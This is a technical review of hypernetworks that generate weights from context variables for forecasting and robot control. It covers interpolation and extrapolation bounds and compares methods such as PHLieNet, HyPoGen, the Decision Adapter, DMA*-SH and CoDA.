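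The number of training contexts needed for a closely spaced grid grows exponentially with the number of context variables. With ten values per variable, a grid has 10 contexts for one variable, 100 for two, 1,000 for three and 10,000 for four. The four-variable grid also covers its range less well. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, the grid spacing is 1/9. With one variable, every context is within 0.056 of a grid point, but with four, the centre of a cell is 0.111 away. Reducing that distance to 0.056 takes 19 values per variable, or 130,321 contexts. Hypernetworks with many context variables therefore have to rely on simpler structure in the ideal weights, such as variables that hardly matter or that act independently.

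More data from the same contexts reduces ε but leaves δ unchanged. Once ε is small, only new contexts reduce the rest of the bound.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) supports this on a large scale, though with an attention-based controller rather than a hypernetwork. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying in size, number of knees and range of joint movement. They held out 20% of the robots and trained controllers on 5% to 100% of the rest. Within each type of robot, increasing the share from 5% to 100% could double the reward on held-out robots. Adding robots also helped more than adding data from a small, fixed set of robots. The gains levelled off at around 100 training robots for four-legged and six-legged robots, but continued for humanoids, which are less stable and harder to control.

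*OmniAct* (2026) likewise found that the number of training bodies drove performance on held-out simulated robots. Giving the controller a graph of how each robot's parts connect helped a little on robots similar to the training ones and appeared to help much more on one robot at the edge of the training distribution. A better description of the context therefore seems to matter more at the edge of the training distribution, while more training contexts fill the gaps within it.

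### Forecasting physical systems between known settings

Vlachas and colleagues tested a hypernetwork called PHLieNet on six simulated systems, each with one varying parameter. PHLieNet receives the parameter and generates a convolutional network that predicts the system's next state from its recent states. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so errors build up.

The embedding comes from a radial-basis layer, which computes it from distances to reference points called anchors. The anchors sit at equal intervals along the parameter's range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each has a position pᵢ and a learned vector eᵢ. For a parameter value p, the embedding is a weighted average of these vectors,

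z = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₙeₙ

where each coefficient falls with the distance from p to the anchor:

αᵢ = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−(p − pₖ)²/2σ²)

The division makes the coefficients add up to 1. With the paper's setting of σ = 0.2 and just three anchors at 0, 0.5 and 1, a parameter value of 0.1 gets 87% of its embedding from the first anchor, 13% from the second and almost nothing from the third. A small network with two hidden layers then turns z into the weights.

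This design favours interpolation. A wide σ makes the embedding change gradually, which helps keep K_h small. Most of the models also had only 16 or 32 anchors for 50 training values, so neighbouring values had to share anchors and the layer could not store a separate vector for each. Beyond the last anchor, nearly all the weight falls on that anchor and the embedding stops changing. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (Göbel and Cheng, 2026) therefore calls PHLieNet "an interpolation architecture by design".

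For most systems, the researchers trained on 50 parameter values spread evenly over a range and tested on ten others within it. For the Duffing oscillator, they used 100 training values and 50 test values. The paper's general description calls the interpolation values a subset of the training values, but in its descriptions of the individual systems, the two sets are chosen separately. The table shows how long the forecasts stayed within a relative error of 0.2, in each system's own time units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, receives the parameter by concatenation. A dash means the paper gives no number.

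| System | Training range | PHLieNet | LSTM with the parameter | Convolutional network without the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1 to 8 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Rössler system | 3 to 9 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 23.0 |
| Finance model | 1 to 3.5 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Lorenz system | 10 to 35 | 12.6 | 10.4 | – |
| Chua's circuit | 8.5 to 10.5 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.1 to 0.8 | 24.2 | 22.0 | – |

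PHLieNet's forecasts stayed accurate for longer than the LSTM's on all six systems, but the difference was large only for Van der Pol. On the finance model, a convolutional network that never received the parameter did slightly better than PHLieNet, probably because it could infer enough about the parameter from the last 64 states. On the Lorenz system, all models' forecasts diverged from the chaotic trajectories within 2.5 to 4.2 time units, so most of PHLieNet's lead comes from parameter values at which the motion settles down. In Chua's circuit, the behaviour changes abruptly within the training range, which violates the smoothness condition, and PHLieNet's advantage over concatenation almost disappears.

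PHLieNet also differs from the concatenation baseline in architecture, since it generates a convolutional network and the baseline is an LSTM. When neither network received the parameter, the convolutional network outperformed the LSTM on three of the four systems for which the paper gives both numbers, so part of PHLieNet's lead may come from its architecture. The fairest baseline would have been a convolutional network with the parameter appended to every state. Vlachas and colleagues say that adding the parameter to a convolutional network is not straightforward, but Göbel and Cheng did it this way.

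Göbel and Cheng then fine-tuned a copy of this shared network at each parameter value, using the common starting point to try to keep the neurons in the same roles. They trained a generator, JEPAWG, on the resulting weights. At held-out values inside the range, JEPAWG's forecasts were competitive with PHLieNet's, although its training did not include the forecasting error. On all four systems tested, its weights also gave accurate forecasts for longer than the fine-tuned weights it had learned from. Each fine-tuning run adds some random variation to the weights, and a smooth generator averages it out.

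JEPAWG can also be used to estimate how fast the ideal weights change. In the Lorenz system, with the other two parameters at their usual values, the generated weights changed fastest at a parameter value of about 24.5, close to the value of 24.74 at which the system's steady states lose stability. K_θ is thus much larger in some parts of the range than in others, and training contexts are most useful where it is large. Vlachas and colleagues also recommend denser sampling near such transitions. Göbel and Cheng found no discernible sign of the transitions in how fast PHLieNet's own weights changed, so those weights are little help in choosing where to sample.

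### Controllers for new speeds and body sizes

*Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues, 2022) applied interpolation to control. Its hypernetwork, HyperZero, takes a desired speed, a body dimension or both, and generates a controller for one of three simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker or a finger that spins an object.

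They first trained a separate agent in every context for a million steps with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recorded ten runs of each finished agent. The hypernetwork learned from the states and actions in these recordings rather than from the agents' weights, so it avoids the problems of copying weights. It also generates a second network, Q, which estimates the future reward of an action. The training loss penalises errors in the actions and in these estimates. A further term,

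[r + γQ(s′, a′) − q\*]²

compares the recorded agent's estimate q\* with the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, where a′ is the action that the generated controller would take there. It pushes the two generated networks to agree with each other. In ablations, both the second network and this extra term helped, but the gains were small.

For the cheetah, the 40 desired speeds ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, excluding zero. Torso length took 41 values between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of five random splits used 85% of the contexts for training and the rest for testing. HyperZero clearly outperformed a concatenation controller with the same context encoder and training losses, for every body and every type of variation.

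These are easy interpolation tests. With 34 of the 40 speeds in training, both immediate neighbours of a held-out speed inside the range are training speeds about 76% of the time. On average, about 6% of held-out speeds lie below the lowest or above the highest training speed, so the splits also include slight extrapolation. When speed and torso length vary together, each held-out context is a new combination of values seen in training, but it usually has close neighbours on the grid, so this is only a mild test of recombination.

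### Interpolation from fewer contexts

*HyPoGen* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by training on a random 20% of the contexts and testing on the other 80%, so the cheetah's hypernetwork learned from only eight speeds. On average, about 22% of the test speeds lie outside the range of such a training set, so the test is mostly interpolation across wide gaps, with some extrapolation at the ends.

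Their hypernetwork, also called HyPoGen, receives the same description of the context as HyperZero, but generates the controller in eight steps that imitate training. It starts from learned weights θ₀ and updates them repeatedly:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + λₖ(θₖ₋₁, z) · ψₖ(θₖ₋₁, z)

Here λₖ acts as the step size and ψₖ as the gradient. Small networks predict λₖ and ψₖ from the current weights and the context embedding z, so HyPoGen needs no data from the new context. Inside ψₖ, separate networks estimate the factors of the chain rule for each layer of the controller. To save memory, the updates act on a compressed version of the weights. The training data are again recordings of expert agents. The error in the predicted actions fell with every step (on the cheetah, from 71.5 after the first to 1.6 after the eighth), which suggests that the steps refine the controller gradually.

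The table shows average rewards in the test contexts, calculated here as the mean over the three bodies. The maximum is about 1,000. The experts are agents trained separately in each test context.

| What varies | Concatenation | HyperZero | HyPoGen | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 322 | 540 | 697 | 856 |
| Body dimension | 440 | 691 | 763 | 940 |
| Both | 277 | 450 | 466 | 885 |

Both hypernetworks did much better than concatenation. But when speed and body dimension varied together, both reached only about half the experts' reward, and HyPoGen's lead over HyperZero nearly disappeared. Although the training sets for this test contained 16 to 21 contexts, compared with six to eight for a single variable, they covered the two-dimensional range more thinly, as expected from the grid calculation.

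A further experiment varied the number of training speeds for the cheetah while testing on a fixed half of the speeds. With 5% of the speeds in training, HyperZero scored 386 and HyPoGen 645. With 20% the scores were 668 and 755, and with 50% they were 854 and 884. HyPoGen's structure therefore helped most when training contexts were scarce. In another test, Ren and colleagues trained only on speeds 1 and 10 and tested on 2 to 9. This is still interpolation, but some test speeds are 4 units from the nearest training speed. HyperZero's reward dropped considerably between the two training speeds, while HyPoGen's stayed fairly stable.

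The ablations only weakly support using several steps. HyPoGen scored 746 with one step, 826 with five, 857 with eight and 818 with twenty. The standard eight-step configuration scored 819 in the main comparison, so differences of 30 or 40 points could come from chance or the choice of contexts.

The evidence for plain hypernetworks is weaker on a second set of tasks, in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or moves it to a target. The contexts varied in the size of the cube, the length of the arm, and the stiffness and damping of the arm's controller. Training used 30% of the values. The table gives percentage success rates in training contexts and then in test contexts.

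| Task and context variable | Concatenation | HyperZero | HyPoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, cube size | 95 / 90 | 93 / 87 | 89 / 86 |
| Lift, damping | 98 / 56 | 92 / 31 | 96 / 93 |
| Lift, stiffness | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 97 |
| Move, cube size | 87 / 70 | 78 / 26 | 82 / 73 |
| Move, damping | 63 / 39 | 0 / 0 | 68 / 41 |

HyperZero's 0% on stiffness is not evidence about interpolation, because it never learned the training contexts either. Its drop from 78% in training to 26% when moving cubes of new sizes is a failure to interpolate. In all eight combinations of task and context variable, concatenation did at least as well as HyperZero in the test contexts, the reverse of the result with the three moving bodies. Generating weights evidently does not guarantee better interpolation.

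HyPoGen was also the largest model, with 70 million parameters, compared with 25 million for HyperZero and 0.7 million for concatenation. Size alone doesn't explain its results, though, because the baselines' test results mostly got worse when Ren and colleagues enlarged them to a similar size. For moving a cube with arms of new lengths, enlarging the concatenation model raised its success rate from 47% to 61% in training contexts but lowered it from 44% to 27% in test contexts.

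Ren and colleagues also report results for "out-of-distribution" contexts, meaning those more than one standard deviation from the average training context. If contexts are spread evenly over a range, about 42% of the range meets this definition. A speed of 8 counts as out-of-distribution even if 7.5 and 8.5 were both in training, so good scores in this category are mostly further evidence of interpolation.

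## Contexts that require incompatible behaviour

The bound on interpolation error assumes that the ideal weights change gradually with the context. Reversing a motor's wires changes the ideal weights abruptly, because every command that pushed the robot forwards now pushes it backwards. The robot looks the same until it moves, so the model may also have to infer how the motor is wired.

### Why averaging fails

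Suppose a cart is at position s relative to a target, and a command u moves it to

s′ = s + cu

where c is 1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring. With normal wiring, the command −s takes the cart straight to the target. With reversed wiring, the right command is s. The average of the two is zero, so the cart never moves, as in the earlier motor example. Always using −s fails too, because with reversed wiring it gives s′ = 2s, and the distance doubles at every step.

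A small change in a measured context can have the same effect. If c can be any number except zero, the right command is −s/c. At s = 1, this is −10 for c = 0.1 and 10 for c = −0.1. If the motor accepts only commands between −1 and 1, the best command jumps from full power in one direction to full power in the other as c crosses zero. Adding training contexts near zero narrows the range in which a smooth generator produces the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't remove the jump.

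### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

Benad and colleagues call a set of contexts overlapping if one context-blind policy can do well in all of them, and non-overlapping if none can. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a context-blind policy uses only the current state. Let J_c(π) be the average total reward of policy π in context c, rescaled by fixed bounds for each task, and let π\*_c be the best policy for that context. The contexts are non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every context-blind policy π satisfies

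max over c of [J_c(π\*_c) − J_c(π)] ≥ ε

This means that every such policy falls short of the best by at least ε in at least one context. Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every set of contexts non-overlapping, because ε can be tiny and one policy is rarely perfect in every context. In practice, Benad and colleagues classified tasks by whether the context reverses or swaps motor commands, and by how well context-blind agents did in experiments.

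The shortfall can be large, as Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, proved for a simple navigation problem. The context is the position of a goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by γ. If N goals lie far apart, with at least d steps between them, a deterministic context-blind policy has to visit them one after another. From some starting points, its average value is at most this fraction of the best possible:

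(1 − γ^(Nd)) / (N(1 − γ^d))

For four goals, γ = 0.99 and d = 100, the limit is 39%, and it falls towards 1/N as the goals move further apart. If the goals overlap, the agent can head for the area they share. If each goal has a radius of five steps, the agent then keeps more than γ⁵, or 95%, of the best value, however many goals there are.

The same system can belong to either category, depending on the range of contexts. Beukman and colleagues simulated a system in which the agent must keep a number x near zero and the context c multiplies the effect of its action. When they trained agents at c = 1 and 5 and tested them from 0 to 10, a context-blind agent did only slightly worse than one using concatenation. When they trained at −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested from −10 to 10, the context-blind agent failed completely.

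### The Decision Adapter

Beukman and colleagues designed a hypernetwork called the Decision Adapter to give an agent different behaviour in different contexts. The policy network first turns the state into 256 features x. An adapter then compresses them to 32 numbers, applies a ReLU, expands the result back to 256 numbers and adds it to the original features:

x̃ = x + W_up(c) · ReLU(W_down(c) · x)

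The hypernetwork generates both matrices and their biases from the true context, and all contexts share the rest of the policy network. The critic, which estimates future reward, has its own adapter. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains all the parts together. With chunking, the policy's hypernetwork has about 16,000 parameters. A version that generated all the weights at once had about 1.7 million parameters and did slightly worse.

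In the test from −10 to 10, the adapter received a reward of about 190 out of a possible 200, more than concatenation and two other context-aware methods. Most of these methods did well in the training contexts, but the adapter did best outside the training range. Beukman and colleagues also tested an adapter with fixed weights that received the context as an input. This version did much worse, which suggests that the gain came from generating the weights rather than from the extra layers.

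### How DMA\*-SH infers and uses the context

The Decision Adapter needs the true context, which may be unavailable if a motor fault is hidden. DMA\*-SH, the method of Benad and colleagues, infers the context from a window of 24 recent transitions for the simplest systems and 128 for the others. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a and the resulting change in state Δs.

The encoder reads a random fifth of these transitions in random order. During training, it also replaces 40% of the states, actions and changes with zeros, so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It normalises the size of its inputs and passes them through an LSTM, which produces an embedding z of eight numbers. The eight numbers form two groups of four, and a softmax makes the numbers in each group positive with a sum of 1, so an unusual context can't produce an unusually large embedding.

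A hypernetwork turns z into the weights ω of an adapter with the same structure as the Decision Adapter's. This adapter is part of a dynamics model f, which predicts the next change in state. The loss is

L = ‖f(s, a; ω) − Δs‖²

and it trains the encoder, the hypernetwork and the dynamics model together. In the cart example, the change in state is cu. Assuming the wrong wiring gives a squared error of 4u², and predicting no movement gives u². Every nonzero command therefore provides evidence about the wiring, whereas a reward that arrives only at the target provides none until the cart gets there.

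The policy and the critic each have an adapter, and both adapters use the same weights ω. Rewards train the other weights in both networks, but the gradient stops at ω, so rewards cannot change the encoder or the hypernetwork. The policy therefore has to learn features that work with the adapter it receives. If ω changes in a consistent way when the wiring is reversed, the policy's other layers can learn to turn that change into a reversed command.

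When Benad and colleagues let the policy's gradient update the shared hypernetwork instead of stopping it, reward fell to almost zero on the non-overlapping tasks they tested. Separate hypernetworks for the dynamics model, the policy and the critic also did worse than a shared one. In a new context, all the trained parameters stay fixed, and ω changes only as new transitions enter the window.

### The Actuator Inversion Benchmark

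To test these methods, Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which has 14 simulated tasks. In five, the context can reverse the motors. In three others, it can swap two control channels, so that a command for a robot arm's shoulder moves its wrist instead. Another task has two continuous coefficients, and the right action changes direction when the first coefficient changes sign. These nine tasks count as non-overlapping. The other five vary only quantities such as gravity, friction and motor strength, and count as overlapping.

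The tasks with reversed or swapped motors also vary a continuous quantity. For a pole balanced on a cart, this is the pole's length, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.85 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.85 to 2 in extrapolation. The training, interpolation and extrapolation sets contain 20 contexts each, and both wirings occur in all three. As in the earlier example of a mass and a sign, only the continuous quantity is new in a held-out context.

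Concatenation and the Decision Adapter receive the true context, while domain randomisation receives only the current state. Amago, a recurrent agent with many more parameters, relies on its memory. DMA infers the context by predicting the dynamics, as DMA\*-SH does, but appends the embedding to the inputs of the policy and critic. DMA\* adds normalisation and masking to DMA, and neither uses a hypernetwork. DMA-Pearl instead pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, which suits gradual variation better than two separate wirings.

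Averaged over all three sets of contexts and ten training runs, the normalised scores on non-overlapping tasks were 0.41 for domain randomisation, 0.74 for concatenation, 0.77 for the Decision Adapter and 0.80 for DMA\*-SH. On overlapping tasks they were 0.71, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.76, in the same order. These averages include the training contexts, so the table shows the held-out sets separately. For every method, the training score was within 0.01 of the interpolation score.

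| Method | Non-overlapping, interpolation | Non-overlapping, extrapolation | Overlapping, interpolation | Overlapping, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Amago | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Concatenation | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| DMA | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| DMA-Pearl | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
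| DMA\* | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

Domain randomisation did especially badly on a task in which the agent must move a point mass to a target. It scored 17 out of 100 in the training contexts, compared with 75 for concatenation and 78 for the Decision Adapter. This was worse than mastering one context and failing completely on the other, which would have scored almost 40 if both contexts were equally common.

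Domain randomisation scored 54 when the context swapped the two directions of force instead of reversing them. Averaging does less damage under a swap. If the right command is (a, b) in one context and (b, a) in the other, the average is (a + b)/2 along both axes, which loses only the difference between them, whereas opposite commands average to zero.

### Knowing the context and generating weights

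Most of the improvement on non-overlapping tasks comes from having information about the context. Outside the training range, domain randomisation scored 0.37, while concatenation with the true context scored 0.64. The Decision Adapter, which uses the same information to generate weights, scored 0.69. DMA\*-SH scored 0.73, and concatenation achieved three-quarters of that gain over domain randomisation.

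The methods that infer the context show a similar pattern. Normalisation and masking raised DMA's extrapolation score from 0.61 to 0.68, and the shared hypernetwork raised it to 0.73. However, DMA\*-SH also uses more masking than DMA\* (40% instead of 20%), so the hypernetwork may not account for all of the second increase. Benad and colleagues compared masking rates and types of normalisation on six of the benchmark's tasks using scores that included held-out contexts, which may have given their method a slight advantage.

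Amago did about as well as concatenation on non-overlapping tasks without receiving any context, presumably because its memory let it infer the wiring.

The benefit of generating weights also varied widely between tasks. On the task with two coefficients, concatenation scored 126 out of 200 outside the training range, while the Decision Adapter scored 172 and DMA\*-SH scored 173. On a running cheetah with reversible motors, concatenation scored highest, with 279 out of 1,000, compared with 241 for the Decision Adapter and 252 for DMA\*-SH.

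In the point-mass task, DMA\*-SH's embeddings for different masses under the same wiring had cosine similarities close to 1, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 between wirings. The hypernetwork therefore generated nearly the same weights for every mass under a given wiring, and worked much like a switch between two controllers. This was enough to score well on new masses because mass had little effect on the right action, so those scores are weak evidence that the hypernetwork can generate suitable new weights.

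Arm length seems to matter more in the harder version of a task where a robot arm must reach a target. The embedding soon captured the wiring, but its information about arm length kept increasing along with the reward. So here DMA\*-SH probably did adjust its weights to the new body.

### When ignoring the context is enough

On overlapping tasks, concatenation did no better on average than domain randomisation, and generating weights helped only slightly. For a two-legged walker outside the training range, domain randomisation scored 578 out of 1,000, concatenation 546, the Decision Adapter 582 and DMA\*-SH 588. These differences are small enough that the simplest method would be a reasonable choice.

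In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, with varying gravity and string length, the two hypernetworks did worse than concatenation outside the training range. The Decision Adapter scored 691 and DMA\*-SH scored 719, compared with 821 for concatenation with the true context and 784 for DMA with an inferred one. All four scored about 975 within the training range, so those scores did not predict the difference.

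Context can speed up learning even when a policy that ignores context would eventually do well. In a pole-balancing task where only the pole's length varied, Beukman and colleagues found that the agent that ignored context needed more than 600,000 training steps to reach an average reward of 400, while agents using concatenation or the Decision Adapter needed fewer than 100,000.

They also added context variables that had no effect on the pole, set to 1 in training and 0 in testing. Concatenation performed much worse as the number of these variables grew. The Decision Adapter stayed fairly stable, and with 100 irrelevant variables it clearly outperformed concatenation with only 20. When the irrelevant variables stayed close to 1 in both training and testing, the methods performed similarly. The adapter did better here mainly because it depended less on irrelevant inputs that later changed.

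### Errors and costs

When Beukman and colleagues added random noise to the context in the pole-balancing task, the Decision Adapter's performance declined gradually. It outperformed the context-blind agent until the noise had a standard deviation equivalent to about 3 metres of pole length.

DMA\*-SH infers the context through its dynamics model, and Benad and colleagues warn that the model's errors can carry over into the embedding. They expect the method to work less well when the context changes the reward, since it learns about context only by predicting movement. A hypernetwork that is too small may fail to represent the necessary changes, while one that is too large can overfit. Training DMA\*-SH is 79% slower than training DMA and uses 22% more peak memory, but it is faster than training the Decision Adapter.

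### A reversal absent from training

When Beukman and colleagues trained the Decision Adapter only on positive values of c and included negative values in the test, it generalised poorly. Generated weights can reverse a sign exactly, but the positive contexts all require the same direction of action, so the hypernetwork can't learn from them that the direction should change below zero. Including both signs in training wasn't always enough. Training at −0.1 and 0.1 gave poor results over the full range, and a single pair of larger values worked better.

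Knowledge of the dynamics could supply some of the missing information. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation of how dynamics and rewards change around one training context to create data for nearby contexts. For the cart, the approximation is exact for every c, because s′ = s + cu is linear in c. An approximation around c = 1 would correctly predict the cart's movements at c = −1, and an agent could learn the reversed command from those predictions.

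This works because the movement changes smoothly with c even though the right command jumps. It requires knowing the rate at which the movement changes with c, which cannot be learned from experience at c = 1 alone. If the context is only a label for a type of fault, there is no such rate. The paper's experiments cover environments in which dynamics and rewards vary in a regular way with the context, so they do not show that the method can handle an unfamiliar fault.

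## Extrapolation beyond the training range

A new context inside the training range has training contexts on either side of it, which limit how wrong the generated weights are likely to be. Outside the range, the training contexts all lie on one side, and the bound on the interpolation error grows with distance from them. Two hypernetworks that generate the same weights at every training context can generate arbitrarily different weights far outside the range. The weights a hypernetwork generates there depend on its activation functions, its input features and how its outputs enter the target network.

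### The running example at c = 4

In the running example, the ideal weight is c² and the training contexts run from 0 to 2. At c = 4 the ideal weight is 16.

A generator that joins the training points with straight lines continues along its last segment, which has a slope of 3.5. At c = 4 it outputs 4 + 3.5 × 2 = 11.

A generator with anchors, like the one in PHLieNet, outputs a weighted average of values stored at reference points, the anchors. Suppose each training context has an anchor whose influence fades quickly with distance. The last anchor then stores a value of about 4 and gets nearly all the weight beyond c = 2, so the output stays near 4 at both c = 4 and c = 400. A wider kernel makes the output smoother between anchors but changes the level where it settles. With PHLieNet's relative width, the last anchor must store about 5.3 for the generator to be exact at all five training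 contexts, so the output levels off at 5.3.

A linear generator that receives c² as an extra feature computes w = αc² + βc + γ. Only α = 1 and β = γ = 0 fit the five training contexts, so the output at c = 4 is exactly 16.

Now suppose the ideal weight follows c² only up to c = 2 and then stays at 4, as it might for a device that reaches a physical limit. The training data are unchanged, so each generator produces the same weights as before.

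| Generator | Weight at c = 4 | Error if the ideal weight is 16 | Error if the ideal weight is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 11 | −5 | +7 |
| Anchors with a narrow kernel | 4 | −12 | 0 |
| Linear in c and c² | 16 | 0 | +12 |

We can tell which case holds only with data from beyond c = 2 or knowledge of how the device works. More training contexts between 0 and 2 would not help, and neither would a test on held-out contexts in that range. The generator with the squared feature interpolates perfectly in both cases, so it would score best on such a test even in the case where it extrapolates worst.

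### What ReLU generators do outside the data

The straight-line generator is a fair model of a common design. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so far enough from the origin in any direction it must follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, asked how soon this happens. For a direction v, they looked at the slope

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

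and proved that it approaches a constant as t grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps. In experiments with other depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range, with straight lines explaining over 99% of their variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

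The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided that the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant in training or when some inputs had only one sign. Both situations are common for contexts, because a factor such as wind may never vary in training, and masses and lengths are always positive.

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the function to be learned. Networks with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other functions. Two-layer networks with squared units extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer networks failed because the extra layers introduce higher powers.

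Xu and colleagues recommend building the required non-linearity into the architecture or the input features, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. In one experiment, a network predicted the motion of bodies under mutual gravity. Given their masses and positions, it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It extrapolated better when the input also included the mass of each attracting body times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. The network could in principle have computed this feature from the masses and positions, but supplying it made the remaining function nearly linear. Supplying the squared context in the running example has the same effect.

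In a hypernetwork, the quantity that becomes linear is each generated weight, which doesn't make the behaviour linear. Consider a target network with two generated weights in a row,

y = w₂(c) · w₁(c) · x

where both weights are linear functions of c. Their product is a quadratic polynomial, and a quadratic polynomial that equals c² at five contexts equals c² everywhere. Zero training error therefore guarantees the correct product of 16 at c = 4, without any squared feature. With ReLU generators the guarantee disappears. They could keep w₂ at 1 and let w₁ join the training points with straight lines, which gives 11 again. The number of generated layers thus affects extrapolation too, and three layers can make the output grow with the cube of the context, whether or not the task calls for it.

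### Forecasts just outside the range

Vlachas and colleagues tested PHLieNet outside the training range on three of their simulated systems, using five parameter values below the range and five above it for each system. They ran several variants with different numbers of anchors and different embedding sizes. The table shows how long the forecasts stayed within the error threshold, in each system's own time units. The LSTM again receives the parameter as an extra input.

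| System | Training range | Test values | Best PHLieNet variant | Variant reported for interpolation | LSTM with the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1 to 8 | 0.4 to 0.8, 8.3 to 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Rössler system | 3 to 9 | 1.8 to 2.8, 9.2 to 10.2 | 29.3 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| Finance model | 1 to 3.5 | 0.55 to 0.95, 3.55 to 3.75 | 30.5 | 20.2 | 25.9 |

Outside the training range, the best PHLieNet variant beat the LSTM on two of the three systems. But picking that variant required the results from outside the range, which nobody has when a new context arrives. With the variants that the paper's summary lists for interpolation, PHLieNet beat the LSTM only on Van der Pol, and even there its forecasts stayed accurate for only about a fifth as long as they did inside the range.

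These test values lie at most about 20% of the range's width outside it. At that distance PHLieNet's embedding still changes, but slowly. With 32 anchors on a scale from 0 to 1, a parameter of 1 gets an embedding centred on anchor position 0.85, and a parameter of 1.2 gets one centred on 0.91. The generator therefore produces similar weights for the new parameter and the last one in the range, which works if the system changes little over that distance. On the Lorenz system, with training values up to 35, every model failed at values from 36 to 40. Vlachas and colleagues think the motion there is too complex for a smooth continuation of the weights.

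*Extending Fourier Neural Operators for Modeling Parameterized and Coupled PDEs* (2026) found a more gradual decline in accuracy on plasma-like systems. It tested ten parameter values at increasing distances from the training range, and every model's error rose steadily with distance. Models that received the parameter as an input still had lower errors than models that didn't, so providing the context can help outside the range even when the model uses it imperfectly.

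### Fitting a context code with CoDA

If nobody knows how the ideal weights change beyond the training range, a small amount of data from the new context can make up for this. In the running example, one observation at c = 4 is enough. If x = 1 gives y = 16, the weight has kept growing, and if it gives y = 4, the weight has levelled off.

CoDA, short for context-informed dynamics adaptation, turns this into a method for larger networks. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, used a linear hypernetwork,

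θ = θ₀ + Wz

where θ₀ holds weights shared by all systems, z is a short code for one system, and each column of the matrix W is a direction in which the weights can move. In the experiments z had at most two numbers. The target network takes the current state of a system and predicts how fast it is changing, and a numerical solver adds up these changes to give a forecast.

CoDA never receives the physical parameters of a system. It learns θ₀, W and one code z for each training system from recorded trajectories. A penalty on the codes and on W keeps each system's weights close to θ₀. For a new system, θ₀ and W stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only z until the forecasts match one recorded trajectory from that system.

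CoDA performs few-shot adaptation, because it needs an observed trajectory from a new system before it can forecast that system. Its scores are therefore not comparable with zero-shot scores such as PHLieNet's. A fair baseline must receive the same trajectory.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues used four kinds of system. The first is a predator-prey model, the Lotka-Volterra equations, with x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators:

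dx/dt = 0.5x − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − 0.5y

Training used four trajectories from each of nine systems, with β and δ each set to 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The other experiments modelled sugar breakdown in yeast (nine training systems), chemicals that react and spread, using the Gray-Scott model (four), and a fluid flow with varying viscosity (five). Each test used four new systems.

The table gives the mean squared errors on the new systems after each method has adapted to one trajectory. MAML adjusts all the weights from a learned starting point. LEADS adds the outputs of a shared network and a separate network for each system. The version of CAVIA shown fits a code, as CoDA does, but appends it to the network's inputs.

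| System (unit of error) | MAML | LEADS | CAVIA | CoDA | New parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey (10⁻⁵) | 3,150 | 47.6 | 6.26 | 1.24 | Three of four outside the range |
| Yeast (10⁻⁴) | 1,081 | 113.8 | 2.37 | 1.86 | Inside |
| Gray-Scott (10⁻³) | 2.25 | 1.36 | 1.62 | 0.74 | Probably inside |
| Fluid flow (10⁻⁴) | 51.1 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 9.65 | Inside |

The Gray-Scott entry is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists values about ten times too large for one parameter, while a caption elsewhere gives a value inside the range.

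CAVIA is the most informative comparison for CoDA because it also fits a code and differs mainly in how the code enters the network. CoDA's error was 21% to 80% lower than CAVIA's. The gap was largest for the predator-prey model, the only system whose new values lie clearly outside the training range, but the systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger gap to that alone.

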